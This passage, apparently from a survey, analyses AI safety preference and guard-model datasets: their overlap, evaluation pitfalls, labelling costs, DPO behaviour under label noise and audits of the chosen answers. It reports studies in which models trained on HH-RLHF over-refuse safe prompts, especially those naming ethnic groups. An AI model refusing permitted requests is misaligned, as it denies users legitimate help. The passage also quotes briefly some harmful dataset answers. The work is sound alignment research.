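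The answers vary even less than the prompts. The Alpaca models that generated the answers in BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are all built on versions of Llama. Eight models generated most of the answers in WildGuardMix, including GPT-3.5 and several others unrelated to Llama, but three of the eight are Llama models or derive from one. A weakness typical of Llama's harmful answers, such as vague or incomplete instructions, could therefore be common in three of the four datasets. A classifier trained on them might learn to recognise harm in that form and miss more competent harmful answers.

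BeaverTails adds the least new information to a mixture of these four datasets because it shares prompts with HH-RLHF and annotation guidelines with PKU-SafeRLHF. Its repeated labels are still useful because they show where annotators disagreed. Aegis is often added as a fifth dataset. Some of its labels come from a different group of human annotators, which gives another opinion on what is harmful, but many of the prompts they judged also came from Anthropic.

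## What shared data does for reproducibility and cost

Mixing the four datasets adds less variety than their sizes suggest, but teams that train or test on the same files can compare their results and avoid paying for new labels. How much they gain depends on choices that aren't clear from a dataset's name.

### What two scores need to have in common

Suppose two teams each train a model on BeaverTails and each publish a score. By downloading the same release, they start from the same prompts, answers and labels. If they also follow the same split, meaning the division into training and test data, they test on the same items. They still make several choices of their own:

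- They choose a release and a way of reading its labels. The larger BeaverTails release has more than three annotations per question-answer pair, so a team can use them all, take the majority or pick one.
- They choose a subset. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended DPO to balance helpfulness against harmlessness. They used 10,000 BeaverTails items and made their own split of 80% for training, 15% for development and 5% for testing.
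- They choose what to filter out. Chehbouni and colleagues report that 45% of the preferred answers in BeaverTails are harmful, so a team that drops these answers trains on very different material from a team that keeps them.
- They choose a base model, the training settings and a random seed, which fixes chance elements such as the order of the training examples.
- They choose a judge. A chat model writes new answers, which have no labels in the dataset, so people or another model must assess them.

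Which of these must match depends on the question. A developer comparing two guard models on a test needs the same test items, labels and scoring rule for both. A researcher who wants to attribute the difference to a new training method also needs the same training data and base model, and enough runs to rule out chance.

### Training data and training method in a set of guard models

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) provides a good test of how much the data matters. Some guard models are slow because they write out their reasoning before they classify a prompt. The paper's guard, LR-Guard, replaces the written reasoning with 32 learned slots that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters processes in one pass. Eight slots are for the harmless reading of the prompt, eight for the harmful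 reading and sixteen for weighing the two. LR-Guard learns to fill them by imitating ARBITER, an earlier guard from the same group that writes out its reasoning.

Islam and colleagues trained three versions of LR-Guard with the same base model and settings: one on Aegis 2.0, one on WildGuardMix and one on ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot. ARBITER and LEG, a family of lightweight guards, also have versions trained on each dataset. The table gives each guard's F1 on harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix test set.

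| Guard | Trained on Aegis 2.0 | Trained on WildGuardMix | Trained on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG, base size | 75.56 | 86.87 | 66.70 |
| LEG, large size | 79.04 | 87.74 | 67.52 |
| ARBITER | 84.23 | 89.10 | 73.39 |
| LR-Guard | 82.91 | 88.87 | 73.80 |
| Reasoning guard on Llama 3.1 8B | 83.40 | 88.20 | – |
| Reasoning guard on Gemma 3 4B | – | 87.00 | – |
| WildGuard | – | 88.90 | – |

The seven guards trained on WildGuardMix score within 2.2 points of each other, although they vary in size, base model and method. Changing the training data shifts LR-Guard's score by 15 points and the LEG guards' scores by 20, so the choice of data affected the result much more than the choice of method. Method mattered more among guards trained on other data, such as Aegis 2.0, where ARBITER beat the smaller LEG model by almost 9 points.

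WildGuardMix's advantage comes partly from the test. The same project wrote the harm categories for the training and test parts, so a guard trained on WildGuardMix learns that project's distinction between harmful and harmless. The other two tests showed the same pattern. LR-Guard scored highest on Aegis 2.0 when trained on Aegis 2.0 data, and highest on ToxicChat when trained on ToxicChat data.

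Islam and colleagues trained each version once and reported its error rates on the WildGuardMix test. The version trained on WildGuardMix missed 13.4% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 6.1% of harmless ones. The Aegis version missed about as many harmful prompts (12.1%) but flagged about three times as many harmless ones (17.9%). The ToxicChat version flagged few harmless prompts (6.6%) but missed 37.4% of harmful ones. Judged by the WildGuardMix labels, the Aegis version is too strict and the ToxicChat version too lenient. F1 can't show which set of labels is right, so a developer whose rules are closer to those of Aegis might prefer the Aegis version despite its lower score.

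Small differences within the WildGuardMix column mean little. ARBITER leads LR-Guard by 0.23 F1 points, and LR-Guard's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.19. With about 1,700 test prompts, some 44% of them harmful, 0.23 points corresponds to about three prompts. The test's limited size adds more uncertainty, because LR-Guard makes roughly 160 errors and a fresh sample of the same size would change that number by about 12 through chance alone, or nearly one F1 point.

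Most of the table depends on the test set being public. Islam and colleagues adapted the other guards' scores from one of their earlier papers, so they didn't have to run every guard again. Guards "trained on WildGuardMix" can still differ in how they were trained. WildGuard learned to classify answers and refusals as well as prompts. LR-Guard learned from an extended version of the data, with additional annotations marking the words that make a prompt unsafe.

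A common test set does not standardise speed measurements. LR-Guard took 70 milliseconds per prompt on one type of graphics processor when it handled prompts one at a time. The reported times for LatentGuard, a rival, are 38 to 89 milliseconds for prompts in batches of eight, on an unnamed processor. Islam and colleagues warn that such times are not directly comparable. They also compare each guard with its own slower predecessor, but the result depends on which steps are timed. LR-Guard is 133 times as fast as ARBITER at reaching a verdict, but 19 times as fast when both must also produce the final label and list the unsafe phrases.

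### Why F1 scores from different test sets don't compare

The same guard can have very different F1 scores on two test sets even if it makes errors at similar rates on both, because precision depends on how many of the test prompts are harmful. If $r$ is recall, $f$ the share of harmless prompts wrongly flagged and $P$ precision, the share of harmful prompts $\pi$ follows from

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = \frac{f\,P}{r\,(1-P)}.$$

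The table applies this formula to the figures that Islam and colleagues give for the version of LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix.

| Test set | Harmful share of prompts (calculated) | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | about 7% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 69.6 |
| WildGuardMix | about 44% | 13.4% | 6.1% | 89.1 |
| WildJailbreak | about 90% | 3.3% | 9.1% | 97.9 |

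The guard misses a smaller share of harmful prompts on ToxicChat than on the WildGuardMix test, and flags a smaller share of harmless ones, yet its F1 is almost 20 points lower. Harmful prompts are so rare in ToxicChat that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms relative to correct flags. On WildJailbreak, a guard that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, or about 95, where $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are harmful. The published 97.9 is only about 3 points higher.

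Islam and colleagues treat WildJailbreak as out-of-domain because the guard did not train on it. But the Allen Institute used the same method to disguise prompts for WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, so the test gives little evidence of how the guard handles other kinds of jailbreaks.

### Released scoring models and changing judges

Chat models are harder to compare because each one writes its own answers. To help, the Peking University group released the reward model and cost model it had trained on its preference data. Anyone can download these "Beaver" models and score new answers to the same prompts for helpfulness and harmfulness.

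Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, used a method that trains on helpfulness and harmlessness pairs at the same time. The two kinds of pairs often push a model's weights in opposite directions, so the method looks for a change that improves both goals, and limits how far it may favour the one the developer ranks lower. They trained Qwen and Gemma models with about 4 billion parameters, using this method and two rival methods on the same data, and scored all the answers with the Beaver models. They reversed the sign of the cost, so a higher number means a less harmful answer.

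The Beaver scores can be compared with those in other papers if the test prompts, scoring model versions and generation settings match. Chen and colleagues name the "unified" versions of the two models. Zhou and colleagues, who used a Beaver reward and cost model three years earlier, describe theirs only as trained on the full BeaverTails preference data, so a reader would have to check the version before comparing scores. The training data also needs checking, because Chen and colleagues call their task BeaverTails but write that its preference labels come from PKU-SafeRLHF.

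The scoring models were trained on answers from small Alpaca models, but in 2026 they are used to rate longer, more fluent answers from newer models. Using the same scoring models for every method keeps a comparison consistent, but any mistakes they make on these newer answers will affect every method.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model compare pairs of answers, with harmlessness taking priority. They kept the prompts and scoring rules from the Peking University group's Safe RLHF project but replaced the original judge, GPT-4, with the newer GPT-5.1, which they call stronger and more robust. Comparisons within their paper remain valid because GPT-5.1 judged every method, but their win rates cannot be compared with those from GPT-4. If a method won 55% of comparisons under GPT-4 and a newer one wins 65% under GPT-5.1, the improvement may come from the method, the judge or both.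 To tell which, someone would have to run both judges on the same stored answers.

A stronger judge also does not make up for a small sample. Every win rate Chen and colleagues publish is a multiple of 1/166, which suggests that each comparison used either about 166 judgements or 83 prompts with ties counted as half a win. With 166 judgements, two equally good methods would often produce win rates from 42% to 58%. About half of the published rates fall between 43% and 55%, too close to 50% to show which method is better.

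The judges also varied in earlier work. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge harmlessness but GPT-3.5 to judge helpfulness, because rating the helpfulness of answers to red-team prompts violated GPT-4's content policy. In a separate experiment, they used the Beaver models both to relabel their training pairs and to score the results. This fairly tests which training method follows a known goal most closely, but it cannot show which method people would prefer, because the Beaver models are the standard throughout.

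Chen and colleagues published their code, but released only the trained models they found safe in their own tests. Other researchers can repeat the training but can't rescore all the original models with a different judge.

### How prompt overlap inflates reproducible results

A model can score well on a test because it has already seen the test prompts. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) faced this problem in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, which studies whether the last text a model is trained on in pretraining affects how well it keeps refusing harmful requests. They trained six copies of the same early version of an open one-billion-parameter model, each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as general web pages, mathematics or safety material. All six then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same DPO on general preference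 data. DPO made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, but the copy trained on safety material lost fewer refusals than the copy trained on web pages.

The safety material came partly from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, and one of the three refusal tests used 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails. Lu and colleagues found 196 of these 1,000 prompts in the safety material, 185 of them word for word. The other two tests had little overlap, with 2 of 520 prompts in AdvBench and 3 of 200 in XSTest. The overlap could help only the copy trained on the safety material, so it could distort the comparison between the two copies as well as the individual scores.

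Lu and colleagues removed the overlapping prompts and compared the two copies again. During DPO, the web copy lost 32.2 percentage points of refusals and the safety copy lost 24.0, a gap of 8.2 points, compared with 9.1 on the full set of prompts. Prompt overlap probably explains only part of the decrease from 9.1 to 8.2. In a separate run, which also averaged a 9.1-point gap, the gap on BeaverTails was 7.3 points, compared with 5.2 after the removal. But the gap on AdvBench was also larger in that run, at 4.6 points compared with 3.3, and removing two prompts there could hardly matter. The main finding does not depend on BeaverTails, since the largest gap, 16.2 points, was on XSTest.

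The general effect is easy to calculate. If a fraction $o$ of the test prompts also appeared in training, and a model scores $s$ on those and $u$ on new ones, then

$$\text{reported score} = (1-o)\,u + o\,s, \qquad \text{inflation} = o\,(s-u).$$

Suppose a model refuses 95% of the harmful prompts it has seen and 70% of new ones. With the overlap that Lu and colleagues found, its reported refusal rate would be 74.9%, or 4.9 points too high.

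Repeating the experiment doesn't reveal the error, because another team that downloads the same training and test files gets the same overlap and will get about 74.9% every time. Running several seeds only shows that the result is stable. Lu and colleagues used three seeds for their main comparisons, and if they hadn't searched for matching prompts, the close agreement between runs would have made the inflated gap look more trustworthy.

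Training and test data can also overlap within a single dataset. The smaller BeaverTails release has about four preference pairs per prompt. If a developer randomly assigns 80% of the pairs to training and the rest to testing, a test pair whose prompt has four pairs has a more than 99% chance of sharing that prompt with at least one training pair. Splitting by prompt prevents this by keeping all pairs with the same prompt together. Two teams that both report results on "a held-out 20% of BeaverTails" may therefore have run tests of very different difficulty, depending on how they split the data.

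The same datasets can also be used to train the tools that evaluate models. Lu and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of ten phrases such as "I cannot", then checked this rule with WildGuard, which agreed on 97–99% of answers. WildGuard's training data includes prompts from HH-RLHF, which also supplied some of the study's safety material, so WildGuard alone would not have been a fully independent check. The phrase list uses no training data, so its close agreement with WildGuard makes a shared error less likely.

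Public data at least lets others look for overlap. Lu and colleagues could compare the safety material with the test prompts because they had both. Nobody outside Meta can do the same for Llama Guard, whose training data is not public. A search can also miss overlap if it isn't thorough. Nearly all the matches Lu and colleagues found were exact, so the safety material may contain few reworded copies, or their search may have missed some.

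### What the labels would cost to replace

Developers who reuse a dataset save the cost of writing prompts, generating answers and paying people to judge them. The cost of the judgements is the easiest to estimate. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), a study in which workers compared and rated responses about vaccines, reports wages of roughly $15 to $20 an hour. The table uses that wage, assumes one minute per judgement, and takes the number of judgements from each dataset's makers.

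| Dataset | Human judgements | Hours | Estimated wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 162,000 comparisons | 2,700 | $41,000–54,000 |
| BeaverTails (330k release) | 333,963 safety labels and 723,806 preferences | 17,600 | $264,000–353,000 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 265,000 safety labels and 166,800 preferences | 7,200 | $108,000–144,000 |
| WildGuardMix, test part | 5,175 (1,725 pairs, three annotators each) | 86 | $1,300–1,700 |

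These are rough replacement costs, and the real budgets may have been quite different. The figure for HH-RLHF is probably too low, because workers also had to write their side of each conversation. The figure for BeaverTails may be too high, because its annotators ranked several answers at once, and ranking six answers produces 15 preference pairs. Its safety labels alone would cost $83,000–111,000. But 70 people working full-time for the two months that Ji and colleagues describe would work about 24,000 hours, somewhat more than the estimate. The estimate also leaves out the cost of recruiting, testing and checking the annotators. WildGuardMix's training labels came mainly from GPT-4, so reusing them saves OpenAI fees rather than wages.

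Few developers would collect a million judgements if BeaverTails didn't exist, so reusing it saves them the cost of the smaller set they would have made. For example, Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 items, each with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. At the same rates, those 20,000 judgements would cost about $5,000 to $6,700. Training one model took 4 hours of GPU time with their method, or $12 at an assumed $3 an hour, and 13.8 hours with reinforcement learning, or $41. They also saved the cost of supervised fine-tuning by starting from a public copy of the Alpaca model that had written the answers in BeaverTails.

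For small teams, labels can cost hundreds of times as much as computing, so whether many experiments happen at all depends on free labels. New test data costs much less than new training data. At these rates, a team could have three people label a new test set as large as WildGuardMix's for less than $2,000 in wages, plus the cost of writing prompts. This would avoid most of the prompt overlap problem while keeping the savings on training data.

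### Who may use the data

Each dataset has a licence, normally stated on its dataset card, which is its description page on Hugging Face. Some licences forbid commercial use even when the data is free to download. A university group such as Islam and colleagues can still train and publish a research model on such data, but a company that wants to put a guard model into a product may need permission or other data. The savings would then go mainly to academic researchers, and companies would have to pay for their own labels.

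A developer who combines datasets has to check each licence and should also check where the prompts came from. WildGuardMix and BeaverTails both reuse Anthropic's prompts, so the original source's terms may matter as well as those of the newer dataset. The released scoring models and guard models have their own licences. Whether a non-commercial licence on training data also restricts a model trained on it is a legal question that the dataset card may not settle.

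## How faulty preference pairs shape a trained model

Developers who reuse a preference dataset avoid paying for new annotations, but they also train on its mistakes. Annotators sometimes mark the worse answer as chosen, and may do so consistently for certain kinds of prompt. They may also choose correctly between two bad answers. These faults affect a model differently, for reasons that follow from the DPO loss.

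### The DPO loss

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, train with the standard DPO loss. In the notation of the reward model's loss, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(m)\right], \qquad m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

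- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. Training adjusts the model's weights, $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.
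- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the loss holds the model to the reference. With a smaller $\beta$, the model moves further away.
- $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as in the reward model's loss.

The first fraction is the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one under the model being trained, and the second is the same odds under the reference model. The margin, $m$, is positive if training has raised these odds and negative if it has lowered them. Before training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the earplugs answer in the barking-dog example and halves the probability of the shouting answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin rises to 0.14 and the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

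The DPO loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers. A model can lower it by making both answers less likely, as long as the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster. If both answers are bad, DPO can still teach the model which is worse, but not what a good answer would be.

Every pair also starts with the same weight. Chehbouni and colleagues object that in HH-RLHF, a pair about what to write in alphabet soup influences the model as much as one about a violent crime.

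### Random errors

Suppose annotators swap the two answers in a share $e$ of the pairs, and the swaps fall at random. The average loss at margin $m$ is then

$$L(m) = -(1-e)\log\sigma(m) - e\log\sigma(-m),$$

where the first term comes from the correct pairs and the second from the swapped ones. The slope of this curve is $\sigma(m) - (1-e)$, which is zero when $\sigma(m) = 1-e$. The loss is therefore lowest at

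$$m^* = \log\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

| Share of pairs swapped | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 1.39 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |

With no labeling errors, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Random errors create a minimum at a finite margin, which shrinks as the error rate rises. That margin stays positive as long as annotators are right more often than wrong, so random errors weaken the learned preference but don't reverse it. The same holds for a reward model, whose loss has the same form with the gap between two scores in place of the margin.

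The formula assumes that the model can't tell swapped pairs from correct ones and that errors average out over many similar pairs. A large model that trains for many passes on a small dataset can memorise individual pairs, including the swapped ones, and then the errors no longer average out.

BeaverTails gives a real case to work through. Ji and colleagues report that its annotators agreed on 60.91% of harmlessness preferences. Four assumptions turn this into an error rate: the figure is the share of annotator pairs who agree, every comparison has a right answer, all annotators are equally accurate on all comparisons, and they make their mistakes independently. If each annotator is right with probability $p$, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

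$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.6091 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2(0.6091)-1}\right) \approx 0.734.$$

Each annotator is right about 73.4% of the time, so $e$ is about 26.6% and the margin is $\log(0.734/0.266)$, or about 1.01. At $\beta = 0.1$, this margin means that the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown about 25,000-fold since the start of training. The change per token is small, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both answers are 60 tokens long, making each chosen token about 9% more likely and each rejected token about 8% less likely is enough.

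The assumption that all comparisons are equally hard matters most. Annotators would also reach 60.91% agreement if 22% of the comparisons were obvious to everyone and the other 78% were toss-ups. The model would learn the obvious cases with no limit on the margin and learn nothing from the rest. Little would be lost, because a toss-up between two equally harmful answers has no right answer to learn. BeaverTails probably falls between these two cases, with most toss-ups among pairs whose answers have the same safety label.

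It is also doubtful that the annotators' errors were independent. Annotators ranked the answers with the first-stage safety labels already attached, so a wrong label could push everyone who ranked that answer the same way. They could flag a label that looked wrong, and the researchers then rechecked the comparisons. Annotators also rated their confidence in each ranking from 0 to 3, but a developer who trains on the pairs without these ratings gives a guess the same weight as a confident choice.

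### Systematic errors

A model can learn a different margin for each kind of prompt it recognises, and $e$ then means the share of errors within that kind. Suppose annotators got 50 of 1,000 pairs wrong. If the errors fall at random, the best margin is 2.94 for every kind of prompt. If all 50 are instead among the 60 pairs about medication, because the annotators shared a mistaken rule about it, the dataset's error rate is still 5%. The model learns the other 940 pairs perfectly, but the best margin for medication is $\log(10/50)$, or −1.61, so it learns to prefer the wrong answer on those prompts.

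Collecting more data under the same rule would not help, because the model would only learn the wrong preference from more examples.

The most extreme systematic error is a reversed preference column. Ji and colleagues trained a cost model on PKU-SafeRLHF data in which the "winning" answer is the more harmful one. A developer who mistook the winner for the better answer and ran DPO on those pairs would train a model to prefer the more harmful answer in every pair. HH-RLHF carries a similar risk because its red-team workers picked the worse answer in each pair.

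Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO. SFT trains the model to write the chosen answer even when it is merely the less harmful of two, whereas DPO trains the model to prefer it to the other answer.

### What the chosen answers in HH-RLHF look like

Chehbouni and colleagues checked how many chosen answers in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF are worth copying. They read 400 conversations to decide on categories, then hand-labelled a random 10% of the roughly 42,000 chosen conversations. They accepted the crowdworkers' view of which requests were harmful and judged only how the chosen answer dealt with the request.

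| Category | What the chosen answer does | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% | A user calls old people a burden, and the model says this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it |
| Unhelpful | Does no harm only because the model fails, for example by writing nonsense or not understanding the question | 44.5% | Asked for a list of perverse words, the model prints a placeholder |
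| Harmful | Helps with the request or expresses harmful views | 43.7% | Asked how to pay an undocumented worker off the books, the model recommends buying a slave online |

The harmful category makes up nearly half of the sample because workers often had to choose between two harmful answers. In one conversation, a user who claims to be a detective wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The chosen answer asks whether the user has any homeless friends he could pick instead, and the rejected one suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The worker's choice is defensible, but Chehbouni and colleagues call this an illusion of choice, because a reader of the dataset would assume the worker had picked a good answer.

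The unhelpful answers are a systematic fault even though no worker made a mistake. It is sensible to prefer a confused answer to a toxic one, but a model trained on thousands of such choices learns that confusion is a good response to a harmful request.

With 4,200 items, chance could shift these shares by only about 1.5 percentage points. The judgements are less certain, because each item had only one annotator, who had also co-written the audit. In a second check on 400 items, two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.50, or about 70% raw agreement. For instance, one annotator labelled an answer harmful and the other labelled it acceptable when it expressed a wish that the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational. Their category totals were similar, at 184 and 183 for unhelpful, 162 and 170 for harmful, and 54 and 60 for acceptable. The second annotator's counts add up to 413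 instead of 400, so at least one of them must be wrong. The overall shares are more reliable than the label on any one conversation.

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained a classifier on their labels and ran it on the whole harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. The share of answers in each category was similar to that in their audit. This does not independently confirm the audit, because the classifier learned the auditors' own standard. It was also right on only 52% of acceptable answers, compared with about 80% for the other two categories.

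The same classifier marked 19% of the harmless preferred answers in BeaverTails as unhelpful failures. Since 45% of all preferred answers are harmful, about 45% are neither harmful nor unhelpful, almost four times the acceptable share in HH-RLHF. The comparison is rough because it combines the Peking University annotators' labels with a classifier trained on Anthropic's data.

### What small models learned from HH-RLHF

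To see how these answers affect a model, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B with SFT and then DPO. They chose old models because these had not already gone through extensive safety training. Each model trained on three versions of the data:

- the helpfulness half alone, with 118,263 training pairs
- the full dataset, with 160,800
- a filtered version, with 154,076, which leaves out every pair whose prompt contains one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young"

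The models were tested on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of which look dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Each model wrote 25 answers of up to 50 tokens to every prompt. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a set list, such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness half | 0.10% | 0.08% |
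| | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| | Filtered | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness half | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| | Filtered | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness half | 0.13% | 0.98% |
| | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| | Filtered | 21.41% | 59.30% |

The models trained on the helpfulness half refused almost nothing. Adding about 42,500 harmlessness pairs raised refusals of unsafe prompts to between 44% and 63%, although few of the chosen answers in those pairs are proper refusals. The harmlessness data also made the models less toxic. When given a toxic opening, GPT-2 trained on the helpfulness half produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts for 54% of prompts. Training on the full dataset lowered this to 16%. The effect was smaller in the other two models. Pairs with a bad chosen answer therefore still moved the models in the intended direction, as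 expected from the DPO loss.

The models also refused 16% to 34% of the safe prompts, and many of these "refusals" were failures to answer. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness half. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia apologised, said it didn't understand and asked the user to rephrase. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute this to the many chosen answers that fail in the same way.

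### Identity terms

In the HH-RLHF prompts, "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness half, while "old", "American" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness half. Chehbouni and colleagues suspected that models would learn to associate some groups with harm. They inserted each of 50 identity terms into 25 safe and 25 unsafe XSTest prompts about discrimination.

GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts with "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". The rest of each prompt was the same, so the term caused the difference, although some terms may have fitted the sentences less naturally than others. If a group's name appears in the training data mainly in hostile questions, followed by a refusal or a confused apology, a model can learn to refuse any prompt containing the name. This can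 happen without any labelling mistakes, in which case the fault lies in which prompts the dataset contains.

The filtered version tests this explanation by removing the names. Filtering dropped only 6,724 pairs, about 4% of the training data, but it lowered refusals of safe prompts for almost all of the identity terms. Its effect on XSTest as a whole is less clear. Refusals of safe prompts fell for GPT-2 and OPT and rose slightly for Pythia, while refusals of unsafe prompts fell for all three. The gap between the two rates measures how well a model tells safe prompts from unsafe ones. It went from 27.5 to 26.0 points for GPT-2, from 28.2 to 22.2 for Pythia and from 36.6 to 37.9 for OPT. Overall, filtering made the models refuse less but did not make them better at deciding when to refuse. Chehbouni and colleagues say they did not intend the filtered version as an improved dataset.

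These experiments support the general mechanism better than the exact numbers. The largest model has 2.8 billion parameters, and a larger or more recent model may understand a question well enough not to depend on one word in it. The phrase search counts a confused apology as a refusal, and it may miss a refusal without an apology. For example, when asked about "liquidating" a group of people, GPT-2 trained on the filtered data urged the user to settle the matter amicably, which is a refusal in substance. Each model also went through both SFT and DPO, so it is unclear how much of the apologising came from imitating chosen answers in SFT.

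### Are the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF inverted?

While building a training set called PiKacHHU, Kumar and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to label the answers in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF as safe or unsafe. The policy covered dangerous content, hate speech, sexually explicit material and harassment. The model labeled 82.2% of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF are "effectively inverted".

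An inverted pair has an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected one. Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, which were 16.0% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and 8.0% of the HH-RLHF pairs. All other combinations, including inverted pairs, together made up the remaining 84.0% and 92.0%.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF sample |
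|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | about 0.3% | about 1.8% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | about 81.9% | about 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | about 1.8% | about 85.4% |

Only about 0.3% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs are inverted in this sense. When the judge found one answer safe and the other unsafe, the chosen answer was the safe one about 98% of the time. In almost all the other pairs, both answers are unsafe, and the preference records which is less harmful. A model trained with DPO on such a pair still learns to move away from the worse answer.

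Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who wants to hide a licence plate to steal petrol. The chosen answer discusses where to put the plate, and the rejected one asks whether anything would help. By their description, the chosen answer assists the crime and the rejected one does not, which is the rarest of the four combinations.

They describe the chosen answer in PKU-SafeRLHF as the safer of the two, so they must have used the dataset's harmlessness ranking and not its helpfulness ranking. The 98% figure fits this, because annotators who ranked only by helpfulness would have had no reason to favour the safe answer so consistently. They don't explain how they selected their 43,452 pairs, which are about a quarter of the preference items in the full dataset. The shares in the table may therefore not hold for the rest, particularly since so few of the selected pairs contain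 two safe answers.

The developers' own training results are also evidence against inversion, because training on inverted preferences would have made the models more harmful. Ji and colleagues trained the three Alpaca models on PKU-SafeRLHF and compared each with its original version on harmlessness. The models trained on the two separate rankings with Safe RLHF won 86.5% to 94.0% of the comparisons, and those trained on a single overall preference with ordinary RLHF won 86.1% to 88.6%. The experiments don't isolate the harmlessness ranking, though, because Safe RLHF also uses safety labels and the single preference also reflects helpfulness.

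### Which half of HH-RLHF the sample comes from

The HH-RLHF result depends on which pairs were in the sample. Kumar and colleagues call theirs the "single-turn subset" (conversations with one question) and write that a rejected answer is the less *helpful* one. That is true of the helpfulness half of the dataset, but in the harmlessness half, the rejected answer is the one a worker picked as more harmful.

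At least 4,500 of the 49,388 pairs in the sample must come from the helpfulness half, because the harmlessness half has only 44,849 pairs by Chehbouni and colleagues' counts. The real number is probably much higher, because many harmlessness conversations have several turns. Two answers to a question about cooking are normally both safe, and the preference between them is correct if the chosen one gives better advice. A high share of safe rejected answers is therefore expected in such pairs and is not a sign of bad labelling.

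At least one faulty HH-RLHF pair probably comes from the harmlessness half. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a request for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, which is also in the audit's list of red-team prompts. The chosen answer is "Sure, what's your question?" and the rejected one is a polite refusal. If this is a red-team pair, the worker marked the refusal as more harmful. This looks like a mistake unrelated to helpfulness, perhaps by someone who forgot that the task was to pick the worse answer. The chosen answer does not reveal the address either, so it is closer to the audit's unhelpful category than to compliance.

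A mixed sample would also help explain why the judge labelled only 6.6% of chosen answers unsafe, while the audit found 43.7% of those in the harmlessness half harmful. A more lenient judge would widen the gap too. Kumar and colleagues had two people label 200 answers from their trained and untrained models, 100 that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had labelled safe and 100 it had labelled unsafe. Its labels matched theirs on 93% of the answers. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had labelled an unsafe answer safe. If it made the same kind of mistake on the datasets, the 82.2% for PKU-SafeRLHF is too low and the 87.2% for HH-RLHF is too high.

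### Relative preferences as a design choice

In BeaverTails and its successor, PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues used the harmlessness ranking to record only which of two answers is less harmful, so a chosen answer is not necessarily safe. Separate safety labels record whether each answer is acceptable.

Safe RLHF trains its cost model on both the harmlessness ranking and the safety labels. The model might score two unsafe answers 1 and 3, for example, where the lower score means less harmful and any positive score means unsafe. A developer who runs DPO on the ranking alone loses the information that both answers are unsafe.

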